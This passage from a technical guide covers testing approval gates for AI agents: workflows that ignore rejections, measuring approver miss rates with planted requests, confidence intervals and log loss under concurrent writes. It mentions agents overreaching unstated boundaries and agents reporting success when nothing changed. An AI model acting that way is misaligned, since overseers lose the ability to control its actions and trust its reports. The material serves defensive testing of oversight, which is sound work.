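n8n is a tool for connecting online services into automatic workflows. Three of the four faulty workflows never checked whether the answer was yes or no. One of these published a social media post after the user had rejected it. The fourth workflow did follow its rejection route, but that route marked the item "Approved". An inspector who only checked that each workflow contained an approval step would have passed all four. All 59 workflows completed the approved action because Deng and colleagues left out those that didn't.

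To locate a fault, the tester can look for the first mismatch between the approver's decision, the agent's tool call, the harness's record of what it ran, and the actual effect. If the agent never made the approved call, the problem is in the model or in the information it received. If the agent made the call but it never ran, the harness probably lost it. If the action ran after a rejection, the workflow probably failed to enforce the rejection.

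In these tests, a better model would have fixed only the seven unfinished tasks. The larger failures were in ordinary software, which developers can repair and retest. But the rates don't measure how common each fault is, because Deng and colleagues looked for risky cases and repeated many of them. The 672 CrewAI approvals came from 42 tasks, so the 50% probably reflects the share of test conditions that triggered the fault.

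Each model had a perfect record on rejected actions, but 100 rejections per model is too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 3.7%. The rejections were also explicit, and the frequent overreach in AuthorizationBench suggests that a clear "no" may be much easier to obey than an unstated boundary.

### Measuring the approver

Once the software enforces the approver's decisions, the tester can measure how often those decisions are wrong. Real dangerous requests are too rare for this, and the ones that get through may go unnoticed. Testers therefore usually plant requests they know are bad and count how many the approver allows. The share allowed is an estimate of the gate's false-negative rate, or miss rate.

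A perfect score on 59 planted requests supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 59 would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An approver who misses 5% of the requests they should reject has a chance of just under 5% of catching all 59 in a test, and a higher miss rate would make that chance smaller. With 58 requests, the chance is slightly over 5%. Catching all 59 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the approver's miss rate is below 5%. If the approver misses one request, the test needs 93 requests to support the same claim. Supporting a miss rate below 1% takes 299 requests without a miss.

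The calculation assumes that the planted requests are independent. Fifty-nine versions of the same inflated invoice would mostly test whether the approver notices one trick. The test set should cover the dangers the gate is meant to stop, such as wrong recipients, permanent deletions and leaked data. It also needs harmless requests that look suspicious, or an approver who refuses everything will get a perfect score.

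The overall approval rate can't replace this test, as the earlier comparison of approvers showed, and it is even less informative when danger is rare. If q is the share of requests that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, the approval rate is

(1 − q) × (1 − f) + q × m

Suppose 0.5% of requests are dangerous and the approver refuses 3% of the harmless ones. An approver who catches every dangerous request approves 96.5% of all requests, and one who misses them all approves 97.0%, so a manager looking at approval rates on a dashboard couldn't tell the two apart.

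Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is a good model of how to plant requests safely, because approving the planted command never ran anything dangerous. Each person saw only one such command, so they couldn't learn to expect more. However, one command per person measures the group but can't identify a careless individual. Testing one manager with 59 planted requests, at a rate of one in every 100, would take 5,900 requests in total.

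Many airports test screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and in the EU, screeners who find too few must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. About a third had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted items on average, but they may do worse on real weapons if the fakes are easy to recognise. A payment request planted to test an approval gate should therefore appear on the ordinary approval screen, with a plausible supplier and a believable amount.

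Planting unsafe requests can also change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so reviewers probably do better in tests where half the requests are unsafe, like Hossain and colleagues' study of approval displays, than they would at work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding displays that always contained the letter, with feedback after each, improved detection in the ordinary ones.

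When the students had two letters to look for, their improvement on each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Planting fake invoices might therefore make a manager better at spotting bad invoices without helping much with bad deletions. The miss rate measured during the test may not last once the planting stops, which is a reason to keep planting requests afterwards.

### Putting the error rates in proportion

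A miss rate and a false-positive rate are hard to judge without converting them into numbers of actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous, and the approver has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | about 41 | about 9 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,910 | 9,950 |

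About half of the blocks are mistakes, even though the approver wrongly blocks only one in 250 harmless actions. If only 5 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the approver would catch about 4 and still block 40 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten blocks would be correct. A user might reasonably conclude that the gate was broken and switch it off, although its error rates hadn't changed.

The 17% is also much less certain than the 0.4%, because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions. For small samples like this, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If r is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

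[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With r = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives 9.4% to 29.7%. The approver in the example could therefore miss from 5 to 15 of the 50 dangerous actions. By the same method, it would block between about 29 and 54 harmless actions.

The more familiar formula, r ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n), gives 7.0% to 27.6%, which is slightly too optimistic here. It fails when the approver catches everything, because r is then 0 and the interval has zero width. A team that used it after 59 correct answers out of 59 would report a miss rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

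Measuring a miss rate near 17% to within 5 percentage points requires testing the gate on about 217 dangerous actions. Adding more cases reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. If the test cases are easier to catch than the ones the gate will face in use, the measured miss rate will be too low, however many cases are tested.

### Checking the record

These tests, and any later investigation, depend on the log. Jing's architecture recorded every stage of every action when actions came one at a time, but it lost entries without warning when several processes wrote to the log at once.

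| Simultaneous writers | Log entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve other lines were damaged, and the software that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning. If the losses were spread evenly, then with eight writers the log would have no record of about 3 of the 9 dangerous actions missed in the example, and a reviewer searching it would see no sign that anything was missing.

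Jing fixed the losses by letting only one process write at a time and making sure each entry reached the disk before the next began. No entries were lost in five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A tester can check another system by numbering a batch of harmless actions, sending them from several agents at once and looking for missing numbers in the log. Counting unreadable lines separately should catch damaged entries.

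Testers should also measure speed with a large log. With 50,000 entries, which Jing estimates a gate could accumulate in a month or two, finding the oldest entry took about two-thirds of a second. With an empty log, the whole check took 4 to 6 milliseconds.

Tests can fail silently too. One of Jing's deliberate faults stopped taking effect after a software update, which changed the measured results even though the gate behaved the same. In another test, some attacks never reached the agent, so the gate at first appeared to have stopped them. Each test therefore needs a case with a known result, such as an attack that should succeed when the gate is off.

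### From symptom to fault

The table lists the likeliest fault for each symptom, though several faults can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected action happens anyway | The workflow ignores the answer, or its rejection route has the same effect | Run the request from one saved state with each answer, and compare the effects |
| An approved action never happens, and the agent never made the call | The model lost track of what the user approved | Restate the exact approved action and run the case again |
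| The agent made an approved call, but it never ran | The harness lost the call during the pause | Replay the same calls, approving them separately and then together |
| An action happens before anyone answers | The pause stops only part of the step | Put two actions in one step and leave the request unanswered |
| An action happens twice | The harness repeats the step after the pause, or the gate accepts a used approval | Count the effects of one approval, then submit the approval again |
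| An action happens after the user withdraws approval | The system doesn't check permission at the moment of effect | Withdraw the approval just before the action runs |
| The agent reports success, but nothing has changed | The agent's report doesn't match what it did | Compare the report with the affected system's own records |
| The approver agrees to almost everything | The requests are nearly all harmless, or the approver isn't checking | Plant known-bad requests along with harmless ones that look suspicious |
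| The approver catches fewer planted requests later in the day | Approval fatigue | Plant similar requests early and late, then repeat with fewer requests in total |
| Refusals rise after an update | The new rules are too strict, or a broken check refuses everything | Run requests that should pass, and find the cause of each refusal |
| The gate allows an action, but the sandbox blocks it | The gate and the sandbox have different boundaries | Try the same harmless action in every location the gate allows |
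| The log has fewer entries than there were actions | Simultaneous writers overwrite each other, or the reader skips damaged lines | Send numbered actions from several agents at once, and count gaps and unreadable lines |
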